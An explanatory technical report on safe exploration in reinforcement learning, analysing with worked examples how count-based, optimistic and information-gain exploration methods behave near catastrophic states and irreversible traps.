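# Exploration in reinforcement learning when some states are catastrophic

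## What makes exploration dangerous?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave by acting on its environment and observing the results. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves from one state to another and returns a number called the reward. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery level, the actions might be its motor commands, and the reward might be a positive number for each delivery. The agent usually starts without knowing which actions bring reward, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot predict. Exploration becomes dangerous when an untried action causes a very large loss or leads somewhere the agent cannot leave.

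The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so that earlier history makes no difference. A policy is the agent's way of choosing: it assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows that policy. In tasks with no natural end, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the value of a state s is

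V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where E stands for the expected value and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards that follow from s onward. Other tasks come in episodes. Each episode runs to an end point, and then a reset puts the agent back at a start state. In both settings the agent's goal is a policy with the highest possible value.

An agent that only repeats the best action it has found so far may never discover a better one, while an agent that keeps exploring gives up reward it could have collected. This is the exploration-exploitation trade-off. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) credit Thrun (1992) with an early division of exploration methods into undirected and directed ones. Undirected methods explore at random. The best known, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action that looks best and takes a random action with a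 small probability ε. Directed methods use what the agent has recorded to steer it towards actions it has seldom tried or expects to learn more from. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues find this division too coarse for the current field, and first sort methods by whether the environment's reward affects the choice of exploratory actions. They mention safety as one reason to prefer directed methods, since random exploration can pick the same unsafe action repeatedly. It is not obvious that directed methods avoid this problem.

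### A junction with two doors

Exploration can go wrong even in a very small environment. An agent stands at a junction with two doors. It knows that one door pays 1 and leads back to the junction, but it has never opened the other, which carries a penalty of C (a reward of −C). In the main case C = 99, so opening the unknown door instead of the known one leaves the agent 100 worse off.

The example has two versions. In one, the penalty ends the episode and a reset returns the agent to the junction, where it can open the same door again. In the other, there is no reset, and the agent stays behind the door, where every later reward is 0. An observer who knew the layout would never open the unknown door in either version, but the agent cannot tell from the junction whether a door hides a penalty of 99 or a prize.

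In the version with a reset, the only danger is a large penalty. A catastrophic state is one whose penalty is far larger than any ordinary loss in the task. Here, one visit wipes out the earnings from 99 trips through the known door, but the loss is finite and the agent can keep earning afterwards. The total loss depends on re-entry, which means entering a catastrophic state again after having experienced it at least once. The reset doesn't prevent re-entry, so an agent that enters the catastrophic state once loses 100, but one that enters it fifty times loses 5,000.

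Without a reset, the room behind the door is a trap, meaning a state or group of states from which the agent cannot return to where good reward is available. It would be a trap even if C were zero. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that opens the unknown door at the start incurs the penalty of 99 and also forgoes nearly 10,000 in ordinary reward. Discounting can hide this larger loss. With γ = 0.9, all future reward from the known door is worth only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent treats losing it permanently as no worse than losing the reward from ten ordinary steps.

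A rare catastrophe poses a different problem, because the agent's experience can mislead it. Suppose each opening of the unknown door gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.98 and −99 with probability 0.02. The average reward is 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 99 = −0.02, which is worse than the 1 from the known door. Yet an agent that opens the unknown door twenty times has about a two-in-three chance (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67) of seeing only 2s, and all its data would then favour the wrong door. This can happen with or without a reset, but without one, the agent first sees evidence of the catastrophe when it can no longer use it.

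### The problem as stated in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The problem is to ensure that exploratory actions do not have "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". This covers both the large penalty and the trap, and it allows the agent to take some risk when the value of exploring justifies it. In the paper's running example, an office-cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

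Amodei and colleagues observed that a bad experiment in an Atari game loses some points, while a robot helicopter that experiments badly may hit the ground. Neither epsilon-greedy nor R-max, an older algorithm that treats every insufficiently tried action as if it were excellent, is designed to avoid such outcomes. The researchers also suggested that more sophisticated methods, which follow one coherent exploratory plan over many steps, might do more harm than random ones. They ran no experiment to test this, but a cliff illustrates the reasoning. An agent moving at random near the edge will often wander away, while an agent following a plan to explore the bottom will keep going.

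Engineers can often prevent dangerous actions with hand-written rules. A helicopter's software, for example, can override the learned policy and climb whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. This works only when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. The 2016 paper suggests that an agent might predict many dangers from a little background knowledge. Someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger. The junction example is deliberately harder because nothing indicates in advance whether its unknown door is dangerous. How useful background knowledge is in practice depends on how often real hazards have warning signs.

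### The assumption that mistakes can be undone

Exploration was already a mature subject by 2016, with strong theorems. Most of those theorems rest on an assumption that removes the trap. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, called it ergodicity: from any state, some policy eventually reaches any other state. Informally, they wrote, this means that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". They complained that almost all exploration methods presume ergodicity, and that authors present it as a harmless technicality although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. A crashed helicopter cannot take off again by itself, and a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift does not get back up. (Terms vary here. Many theorists call such an MDP "communicating", and keep "ergodic" for the stronger condition that every policy, however poor, reaches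 every state.)

The reason the assumption matters so much is visible in how theorists score a learner. Regret is the reward lost over time compared with an agent that knew the best policy from the start. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define it after T steps as

regret = Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T),

where ρ* is the best average reward per step that any policy can achieve. At the junction ρ* is 1, and each opening of the unknown door in the version with a reset adds 100 to the regret.

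Their results also use the diameter D. The fastest policy for getting from one state to another takes some average number of steps, and D is the largest of these averages over all pairs of states. For an MDP with S states and A actions, their algorithm UCRL2 keeps regret, with high probability, within a constant times DS√(AT), up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(DSAT). Since √T grows more slowly than T, UCRL2's average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The bound depends on D because a poor action may take the agent to a bad part of the environment, from which it needs about D steps to return. Each mistake therefore loses only a limited amount of reward, so the agent can make many of them while it learns.

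If we remove the reset from the junction, no policy leads back from behind the door. D is then infinite, so the upper bound gives no guarantee. An agent that opens the door at step t ends with a regret of T − t + 100, which grows by 1 with every further step whatever the agent does.

Regret guarantees also depend on a limit on the size of penalties, an assumption that is easy to overlook. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) assumes both that the agent can always recover from a single wrong action and that rewards are bounded, so they can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. At the junction, rescaling turns −99 into 0 and leaves 1 unchanged. Opening the unknown door once then adds only 1 unit of rescaled regret, but any bound in those units must be multiplied by 100 to apply to the original rewards. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is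 a hundred times weaker. If the penalty has no upper limit, the rewards can't be rescaled this way. In bandit problems, where the agent faces a series of single choices and has no states to get stuck in, bounded rewards play the role that ergodicity plays elsewhere, according to *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025). They cap the expected regret from any one action, so trying every action adds only limited regret.

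Resets are the other common way to make mistakes recoverable. If every episode has a fixed maximum length and bounded rewards, even the worst behaviour loses only a bounded amount of reward before the agent starts afresh. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lists periodic resets and communicating MDPs as two forms of the same assumption, and adds a third that is much harder to notice. Some papers measure regret along the path the agent took, comparing its performance only with the best possible from the states it reached. By that measure, an agent in the trap behind the unknown door adds no further regret, since every action there gives a reward of 0 and no policy could do better. A theorem about vanishing regret can therefore hold even for an agent that entered the trap on its first step.

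Plaut and colleagues consider these assumptions unsuitable where stakes are high, because a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They concede that an agent needs some assumption or outside help to avoid catastrophe, since an untried action might be the only way to high reward. But they object to relying on these assumptions where they are false.

Not every irreversible action is dangerous, though. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei object to defining safety as the ability to undo every step, because this rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, it would rule out going through a one-way door into a room with higher rewards. Such a door is not a trap in the sense used here, because the agent can still get good reward after going through it.

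### The island and the count of broken robots

The 2016 paper called for a suite of toy environments in which careless agents come to harm but clever ones can predict the harm. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of small grid environments covering eight safety problems. One of them, island navigation, is about safe exploration. A robot must cross an island to a goal cell, moving up, down, left or right. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. If the robot enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. The next episode starts with a working robot on dry land.

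On the island, unlike at the junction, the agent receives a warning signal. At every step it is given its distance from the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical moves, and its task is to keep that number above zero "even during learning". An agent that used this number could in principle avoid the water entirely. Leike and colleagues trained two general-purpose algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each of 20 runs, and discarded the worst quarter. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but both had stepped into the water more than 100 times. Neither had any mechanism for using the distance signal.

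Many of Rainbow's falls may have come from its schedule of random moves rather than from a failure to learn where the water was. The schedule began with entirely random moves and reduced their share to 1 per cent only over 900,000 steps, so the number of falls is weaker evidence about exploration than it appears. The experiment does show that an agent can break many robots during training and still reach a good final score. The number of catastrophes during training can therefore be completely different from the number under the final policy.

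Ray and colleagues recommend measuring safety during training separately from the safety of the final policy. They ask researchers to report the final policy's reward, whether that policy stays within its safety limits, and the average safety cost over the whole of training. This average should cover everything the agent did during training, because separate test runs would leave out the mistakes it made while exploring.

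An agent can end training within a safety limit even though it broke that limit while learning. In the *CRAX* benchmark, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested methods that learn under a cost constraint, a limit on a safety cost that is counted separately from reward. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods whose training they charted ended within the permitted cost, but three exceeded it during training, and P3O's average overshoot was larger than the entire permitted cost. The fourth, FOCOPS, stayed within the permitted cost throughout but barely learned the task. In two navigation tasks, all four noticeably exceeded the permitted cost, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to the agent having to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. Speeding in a simulator is not catastrophic, and an average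 overshoot does not distinguish one large violation from many small ones.

Low regret does not guarantee few catastrophes either. In the junction with a reset, an agent might open the unknown door in √T of its first T episodes. After 10,000 episodes it has suffered 100 catastrophes, and its average regret is 1 per episode. After a million episodes it has suffered 1,000, and its average regret has fallen to 0.1. Average regret approaches zero even though the number of catastrophes grows without limit, and a test of the agent's preferred action at almost any point would show it choosing the known door. Without a reset, the agent can suffer at most one catastrophe, so the only good result is zero.

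## Do visit-count methods keep going back into traps?

A visit-count method steers the agent towards states or actions it has rarely tried, using exact or approximate counts. At the junction with a reset, such a method encourages the agent to open the unknown door because the door's count is 0. After one opening, the agent has seen the penalty, but the count is only 1, so the method still encourages it to explore the door. Whether the agent goes back depends on how the algorithm weighs the low count against the penalty, which varies greatly between algorithms.

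To simplify the calculations, suppose the reset acts as an ordinary move back to the junction. Both doors then lead to the same place, so later rewards cancel out. The agent compares 1 with −C, after adding the algorithm's bonus for any door it has tried only a few times.

### R-max and the m-th try

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, gave a proof for what had been a rule of thumb. The rule is optimism: treat an uncertain option as if it were as good as the evidence still allows. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, analyse a simple version of the algorithm. The designer chooses a whole number m and supplies an upper bound U(s,a) on the value of taking action a in state s. As long as the agent has tried that action in that state fewer than m times, the pair counts as unknown and its estimated value Q(s,a) stays at U(s,a). At the m-th try, the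 algorithm replaces the bound with an estimate from the data:

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′).

R̂ is the average reward over the m tries, and T̂(s′|s,a) is the share of those tries that led to state s′. The sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′. At every step the agent takes the action with the highest Q.

At the junction, the agent records a reward of −99 after first opening the door, but this doesn't affect Q until the m-th opening. The agent therefore opens the door m times, whether C is 1, 99 or a million. If the designer knows that nothing pays more than 1, the two doors tie and a tie-breaking rule decides between them, so m is the maximum number of entries. With twelve such doors at the junction and m = 5, the agent can make up to 60 entries, 48 of them re-entries. At C = 99, 60 entries produce a loss of 6,000.

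Repetition is useful because a few tries can mislead. The door that pays 2 with probability 0.98 and −99 otherwise has a 90 per cent chance of paying 2 on each of its first five openings. If that happened with m = 5, R-max would fix its estimate at 2 and keep preferring this door, because it ignores all samples after the first m. Over the next 10,000 openings, the agent would have about 200 catastrophes. A larger m makes this less likely, but it also makes the agent enter an always-bad door more times.

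None of this conflicts with the R-max theorem. Strehl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the number of steps on which R-max follows a policy more than ε worse than the best one is at most polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and a few other quantities. They say explicitly that this bound does not restrict "how poorly" R-max acts on those steps, so sixty entries count the same at C = 99 as at C = 1.

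Background knowledge can help in setting the bound U, which can differ between actions as long as it never falls below an action's true best value. If an engineer can certify that nothing good lies behind an unknown door, and sets U for that door below the value of the known one, R-max never opens the unknown door.

The 2002 version, by contrast, uses the observed reward from the first try onward, but until the pair becomes known it also assumes that the action leads to a fictitious state where every reward is the maximum. Suppose the maximum is 2 and the agent plans T steps ahead. The agent then values opening the bad door again at −C + 2(T − 1) and staying with the known door at T, so it goes back only if T is greater than C + 2. At C = 99, that means planning more than 101 steps ahead. For any given T, a large enough penalty therefore keeps the agent from going back. But a larger penalty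 also widens the range of the rewards, R, and the proof requires at least (4NTR/ε)³ tries, where N is the number of states. Doubling the range multiplies this figure by eight.

### A bonus that shrinks with each visit

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, let the evidence count from the start. Their algorithm MBIE-EB computes

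Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a),

where n(s,a) is the number of tries and β is a constant that the designer sets. The last term is an exploration bonus, an extra reward that the algorithm gives itself for trying what is unfamiliar. It shrinks with the square root of n because the likely error of an average does too. An action with n = 0 gets the highest possible value, so the agent still opens the unknown door once.

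After n openings, that door looks worth −C + β/√n. The known door looks worth 1 plus a bonus of its own, which is small once the agent has used it often. Ignoring that small bonus, the agent goes back as long as

−C + β/√n > 1, or equivalently n < (β/(C + 1))².

With β = 10, the right-hand side is 25 when C = 1, and the agent enters 25 times. When C = 99, it is 0.01, and the agent never returns after the first entry. A large penalty therefore protects the agent here, but not under the 2009 version of R-max. Strehl and Littman make a related point about bandit problems, where a method of this kind drops a clearly inferior option early, whereas R-max keeps trying it until it has completed its quota.

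The known door's own bonus delays the re-entries without preventing them. In the case with 25 entries, the last comes only after the agent has opened the known door nearly 59,000 times. Someone who watched the agent for the first thousand steps and saw the re-entries thin out could easily conclude that they had stopped. (MBIE-EB also caps the number of samples it uses for each action. The calculation takes that cap to be too high to matter, a setting that worked better in Strehl and Littman's experiments.)

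The catch is the choice of β. For rewards between 0 and 1, the proof that MBIE-EB learns efficiently uses

β = (1/(1 − γ)) √(ln(2SAm/δ)/2),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, m is the cap on samples and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the largest value any policy could have. At the junction, rewards run from −C to 1, a range C + 1 times as wide, so β must be C + 1 times as large. C then cancels out of (β/(C + 1))², and the number of entries no longer falls as the penalty grows.

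For an agent that maximizes only immediate reward (γ = 0), with m = 1,000,000, δ = 0.05 and C = 99, the formula gives a β of about 300. The agent enters the bad door nine times and loses 900. With γ = 0.9, β rises to about 3,000 and the agent enters about 900 times. The table shows the total number of entries, including the first, for one bad door.

| Penalty C | R-max (2009 version), m = 5 | Bonus with β = 10 | Bonus with β = 3(C + 1) |
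|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 99 | 5 | 1 | 9 |

When rewards can range over 100 units, the average of a few samples may be far from the true mean, and the proof has to cover environments where it is. The scaled bonus looks perverse for a door that always gives a penalty of 99, but a few visits can't establish that the penalty never varies.

The number of entries and the learning guarantee both depend on the bonus. If the bonus is β/n, the agent stops once n reaches β/(C + 1), which means 5 entries instead of 25 at β = 10 and C = 1, and 3 instead of 9 at β = 300 and C = 99. But *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm whose bonus shrinks this fast can guarantee near-optimal learning, because it explores too little. *Improving Intrinsic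 Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) also describes a bonus of 1 for the first visit to a state and 0 afterwards, which gives the agent no reason to enter a second time.

The bandit rule UCB, by contrast, never stops going back to the trap, though it does so less and less often. Its bonus is √(2 ln t/n), where t is the number of steps so far and n is the number of times the option has been tried, so an option's bonus slowly grows while the agent avoids it. With the junction's rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent opens the bad door roughly 18 times in the first 10,000 steps and 28 times in the first million. Lower bounds discussed later in the report show how far such re-entries are unavoidable for any good learner.

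### Counting states that never repeat

Exact counts are of little use when the state is a video image, because almost every image is new and almost every count is 0. Bellemare and colleagues therefore derive a pseudo-count from a density model, a program that estimates how probable an image is, given the images so far. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the agent sees it again, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If real counts lay behind these numbers, ρ would equal N/n and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

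N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

For example, if the probability rises from 10/100 to 11/101, the pseudo-count is 10. An image that resembles earlier ones gets a positive pseudo-count even if the agent has never seen it before.

Pseudo-counts can grow much more slowly than real visits. Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts in Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. By the end of the test, the chicken had been at the start position about 140,000 times and at the top of the screen 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these numbers, and the fraction differed between the two places. If the pseudo-count at the junction rose by 1 for every ten real entries, there would be 250 entries instead of 25.

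*#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) uses a cruder method that also works well. A hash function assigns each state a short code, which similar states tend to share, and the bonus is β/√n, where n is the number of visits to that code. Hashing can reduce re-entry or increase it. If twelve equally bad doors share one code, then at β = 10 and C = 1 the bonus stops outweighing the penalties after about 25 entries in total, compared with 300 if each door had its own count. If a single danger looks different each time and receives a new code at every entry, its count never builds up, and the agent goes back indefinitely whenever β exceeds C + 1.

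R-max and MBIE-EB assign a high value to an action before the agent has tried it. Tang and colleagues, however, point out that their agent must visit a state before it can receive a bonus for it, so early exploration still relies on chance. The agent may therefore enter a catastrophic state by accident, but that first entry earns the largest bonus it will ever receive for that state. Unless the penalty outweighs the bonus, training then makes the agent more likely to take the same route again.

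An agent that uses a neural network may also keep going back after the bonus has become too small to justify it, because the network adjusts gradually, whereas classic methods recompute all values before each action. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that count bonuses are hard to learn from because they keep changing and the agent cannot observe the counts behind them. Adding those counts to the agent's input improved exploration in their experiments. They did not study re-entry, but an agent whose policy lags behind a falling bonus could easily enter the trap more times than the junction formula gives.

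In practice, researchers tune β rather than derive it from a proof. Bellemare and colleagues settled on 0.05 after a coarse search, with a bonus of β/√(N + 0.01), which can never exceed 0.5. At the junction, a bonus that small would not bring the agent back even at C = 1. Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues (2017) also chose 0.05 in *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, for a pseudo-count based on image features. In Freeway, their agent stood still, collecting bonuses for new traffic patterns, and scored 0. The same learner with epsilon-greedy exploration scored 29.9. With β lowered to 0.035, their agent beat the epsilon-greedy learner. Nothing in Freeway is catastrophic, but the result shows that a small change in the bonus can determine whether an agent follows the reward.

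### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaces the visit count with a prediction error. In random network distillation (RND), a target network with fixed random weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network, the predictor, trains on the agent's own observations to reproduce that list. The bonus is the squared error ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², where f̂(x) is the predictor's output. The error tends to be small for observations like those the predictor has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones.

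To check that the error behaves like a count, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number from one other class. The more examples of that class it trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that class. The RND error is therefore an approximate count, though it doesn't shrink exactly as 1/√n. Burda and colleagues also divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much the total of future bonuses varies. This keeps the bonus's scale steady across games and can partly offset its decline as prediction errors fall.

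"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tested RND on six Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. The best known is Montezuma's Revenge, where the player moves through rooms full of deadly obstacles. RND's average score in that game was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without the exploration bonus and 4,753 for an average human.

### When the penalty drops out of the comparison

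The junction formula compares the bonus with a penalty that the agent receives in full. Several common design choices reduce or remove that penalty.

An agent that follows only the bonus ignores C. At the junction it always takes the door with the lower count, so it alternates between the two and enters the catastrophic state 5,000 times in 10,000 openings. Researchers train such agents to see how well they explore without the task's reward. Burda and colleagues found that an agent with only the RND bonus discovered more than half the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

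Burda and colleagues clip every task reward to the range from −1 to 1, a common step in work on Atari games. At the junction this turns −99 into −1, so the agent learns as if C were 1. With β = 10, the number of entries rises from 1 to 25, and each entry still carries a penalty of 99 in the real environment. A designer who chose β with the true penalty in mind may never notice the change. Some games have no such penalty even before clipping. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the score does not fall when the player loses a life.

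Even without an explicit penalty, an agent that dies normally loses everything it could have collected later in the episode. Burda and colleagues remove this loss from the bonus by computing the agent's future bonuses as if the game never ended, so bonuses in the next game count towards the value of an action in this one. They argue for this with the example of Alice, a player who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If her future return were zero after a game over, she might be too cautious to try, even though a game over only means replaying a dull stretch of the game.

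At the junction, with γ = 0.99, ending the bonuses at death reduces the share of catastrophic choices from one half to about one in 10,000 for an agent that follows the bonus alone. If the bonuses continue after death, the agent alternates between the doors, as above. If they end at death, the bad door yields a single bonus, while the known door yields a smaller one at every step. A steady stream of bonuses is worth 100 times a single one, so the agent prefers the bad door only when its bonus is at least 100 times as large as the known door's. Because the bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, this happens about once in 10,000 openings of the known door.

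Stopping bonuses when the game ends deters agents from dying, but it also reduces exploration, which is why designers let bonuses continue. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained only on a bonus explored more rooms when their bonuses continued past the end of the game, and one run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. When Burda and colleagues added the task reward, continuing bonuses still led to more rooms, but average scores were similar.

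The treatment does not extend to the task reward. If it did, an agent might find a reward near the start of the game and keep getting itself killed to restart and collect it again, even without any curiosity.

### Dancing with skulls

Under the heading "dancing with skulls", Burda and colleagues report that once a trained RND agent had obtained all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in the game Pitfall!.

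They tentatively suggest that dangerous states may be hard to reach, so the agent's past experience contains few of them compared with safe ones. If so, the danger helps keep the count low, because an agent that dies beside the skull after a second or two collects far fewer images of it than of an empty corridor. A low count means a high bonus, which draws the agent back. Burda and colleagues also recorded the bonus during one episode in which the agent passed through 17 rooms. It spiked at many of the moments when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, although the agent had already experienced some of these events several times.

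The timing suggests a second cause. Task rewards, unlike bonuses, stop when the game ends, so an agent that dies loses any it still expected to earn. Once it has collected all the rewards it knows how to get, it has little left to lose, and the bonus determines what it does. Burda and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and none of their experiments separates its effect from that of the rarity of dangerous states.

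An agent that jumps back and forth over a skull is surviving, at least for a while. Burda and colleagues' observation shows that a count-like bonus can keep an agent close to danger, but they give no count of deaths, so we can't tell from it how often the agent dies there.

Contact with danger can also be useful. Before count bonuses, most agents never saw most of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. With pseudo-counts, Bellemare and colleagues trained an agent that consistently got through 15 rooms within 50 million frames. An agent that avoided every obstacle after its first death could not have learned to pass them. This kind of exploration is worthwhile in a simulator, where losing a life does no harm, but each such failure would damage a physical robot.

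### Without a reset

If nothing returns the agent to the junction, it can enter the trap only once, and the values of m and β don't matter. With R-max or MBIE-EB, it enters almost immediately, because both algorithms give an untried door the highest possible value. The agent would stay out only if someone who knew more about the door set the bound U lower.

Brafman and Tennenholtz imagine a state in which one action is right and any other leads somewhere of very low value. They argue that a learner without prior knowledge can't be expected to guess the right action, and can learn it only by visiting the state many times. They conclude that their results are mainly of interest where every state remains reachable from every other. Strehl and Littman note that some earlier work assumed resets so that learners wouldn't be unfairly penalised for a wrong first choice.

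The measure of learning used for visit-count methods doesn't reflect the full loss from entering a trap. Like regret measured along the agent's path, it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current state, so walking into the trap counts as a single mistake.

Visit-count methods do return to a catastrophe if a reset allows it. The 2009 form of R-max keeps returning until it has entered m times, however large the penalty. A bonus method returns until its count reaches (β/(C + 1))², so with a fixed bonus that is small relative to the penalty, it enters only once. This protection against repeat entries disappears when the designer scales β with the penalty, clips the penalty or trains on the bonus alone, and it weakens when the approximate count lags behind the real one. No agent returns to a true trap, because none can leave it, and counting visits does not prevent the first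 entry.

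## What does an agent that seeks to improve its model do near danger?

A visit count is only a rough guide to how much an agent has left to learn. The agent may need to open a door only once to learn which room it always leads to, but it may have to cross a patch of slippery ground hundreds of times to learn what its actions do there. In a model-uncertainty method, the agent keeps a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and it gets a bonus for actions whose results should improve the model.

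The simplest bonus is the model's prediction error. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) defines this error as the surprisal, −log p(s′|s,a), where p is the probability the model gave to the state s′ that followed. The surprisal is large when that probability is low. In practice, the paper uses the squared distance between the predicted and actual features of the next observation. Random network distillation also rewards prediction error, but it does not predict the result of an action.

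Information gain instead measures how far the agent's beliefs about the environment move. In Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, the agent gives each possible environment ν a probability w(ν), which an observation changes to w′(ν). The gain is the sum over all ν of w′(ν) log(w′(ν)/w(ν)), which is zero if the observation changes no belief. An agent has to choose before it sees the result, so it needs the gain it can expect. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

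expected gain = H[p(s′|s,a)] − E[H[p(s′|s,a,θ)]].

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a result is. The symbol θ stands for one candidate model, and E averages over the models the agent still considers possible. The first term is the total unpredictability of the next state, and the second is the unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew the right model. The difference is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and which more experience can remove.

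With neural networks, researchers often approximate the candidate models by training an ensemble of networks on the same data. Caron and colleagues show that the formula then measures how much the networks' predictions disagree. For a coin flip, the bonus is zero if every network predicts even odds, because they all agree, and it is the largest possible if half the networks are certain of heads and half are certain of tails.

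### How fast the gain shrinks

For a small table of counts, the expected gain has an exact formula. Suppose an action has two possible results. The agent starts as if it had seen each result once, which amounts to treating every probability as equally likely. If the counts are now a and b, with N = a + b, then

expected gain = H(a/N, b/N) − [h(N) − (a/N)h(a) − (b/N)h(b)],

where h(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. Before any visit, a = b = 1, and the gain is 0.693 − (1.5 − 1) = 0.193, in natural logarithms. The table compares this signal with the surprisal of the next result and with a square-root count bonus.

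| Visits so far | Gain, same result each time | Gain, results split evenly | Surprisal, same result | Surprisal, results split evenly | 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.693 | – |
| 2 | 0.104 | 0.110 | 0.288 | 0.693 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.087 | 0.693 | 0.316 |
| 100 | 0.0041 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.693 | 0.100 |

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) proves that with X possible next states, the gain after n visits is at most X/(n + 1), so it shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Between 10 and 100 visits, the gain for a fixed result falls by a factor of 8.5, while the count bonus falls by a factor of 3.2.

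### At the junction

None of these formulas contains the reward. Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, studied exploration without external reward and judged it by the quality of the model the agent learned. By that standard, a catastrophic state is worth as much as any other state with equally uncertain dynamics. At the junction with a reset, each door always leads to the same result, so an agent that follows only information gain alternates between the two doors, as does one that follows only a count bonus. The information gain from each door soon becomes tiny, but the agent keeps alternating because both gains shrink together.

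*Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) makes the same point with a bandit whose three options have average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and −1, all equally noisy. The options are equally informative, so an agent that maximises information keeps choosing the third, and the number of bad choices grows in proportion to time. A good learner would soon recognise that option as hopeless, and the number of times it chose it would grow only roughly logarithmically with time.

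The penalty deters the agent once the designer adds the task reward to the bonus or imposes a separate constraint, which can be based partly on model uncertainty. Suppose the agent adds η times the expected gain to its reward estimate, and estimates the reward behind an unopened door as 0. After the first entry, it goes back as long as η times the gain exceeds C + 1. With η = 1,000 and C = 99, the gain has to exceed 0.1. The gain is 0.193, 0.137 and 0.104 before the first three openings and 0.084 before the fourth, so the agent enters three times. With η = 10,000 it enters about 40 times. The number of entries grows roughly in proportion to η, whereas with a square-root bonus it grows with the square of β.

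Information gain is also finite before the first visit. At η = 5, the bonus for the unopened door is only 0.97, less than the 1 from the known door, so the agent never opens it. It therefore avoids the catastrophe, but it would also miss a prize if the door hid one instead.

Kandemir and Çelikok show that this quick fading can prevent an agent from learning the best action. The agent may try that action, get a few unlucky results, and lose its bonus for it before it has enough data to correct the mistake. For any fixed weight on information gain, they construct an environment with four states and two actions in which, with probability at least 1/24, the agent permanently stops taking the best action after a limited number of tries. Using the square root of the gain, suitably scaled, restores the learning guarantee but also the slow 1/√n decline that makes re-entry more frequent. For a fixed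 reward function, their guarantee for the repaired bonus is no better than the one for a bonus based on visit counts. The repaired bonus has an advantage when someone chooses new reward functions after seeing the agent's data, because it ignores reward and so stays valid for all of them.

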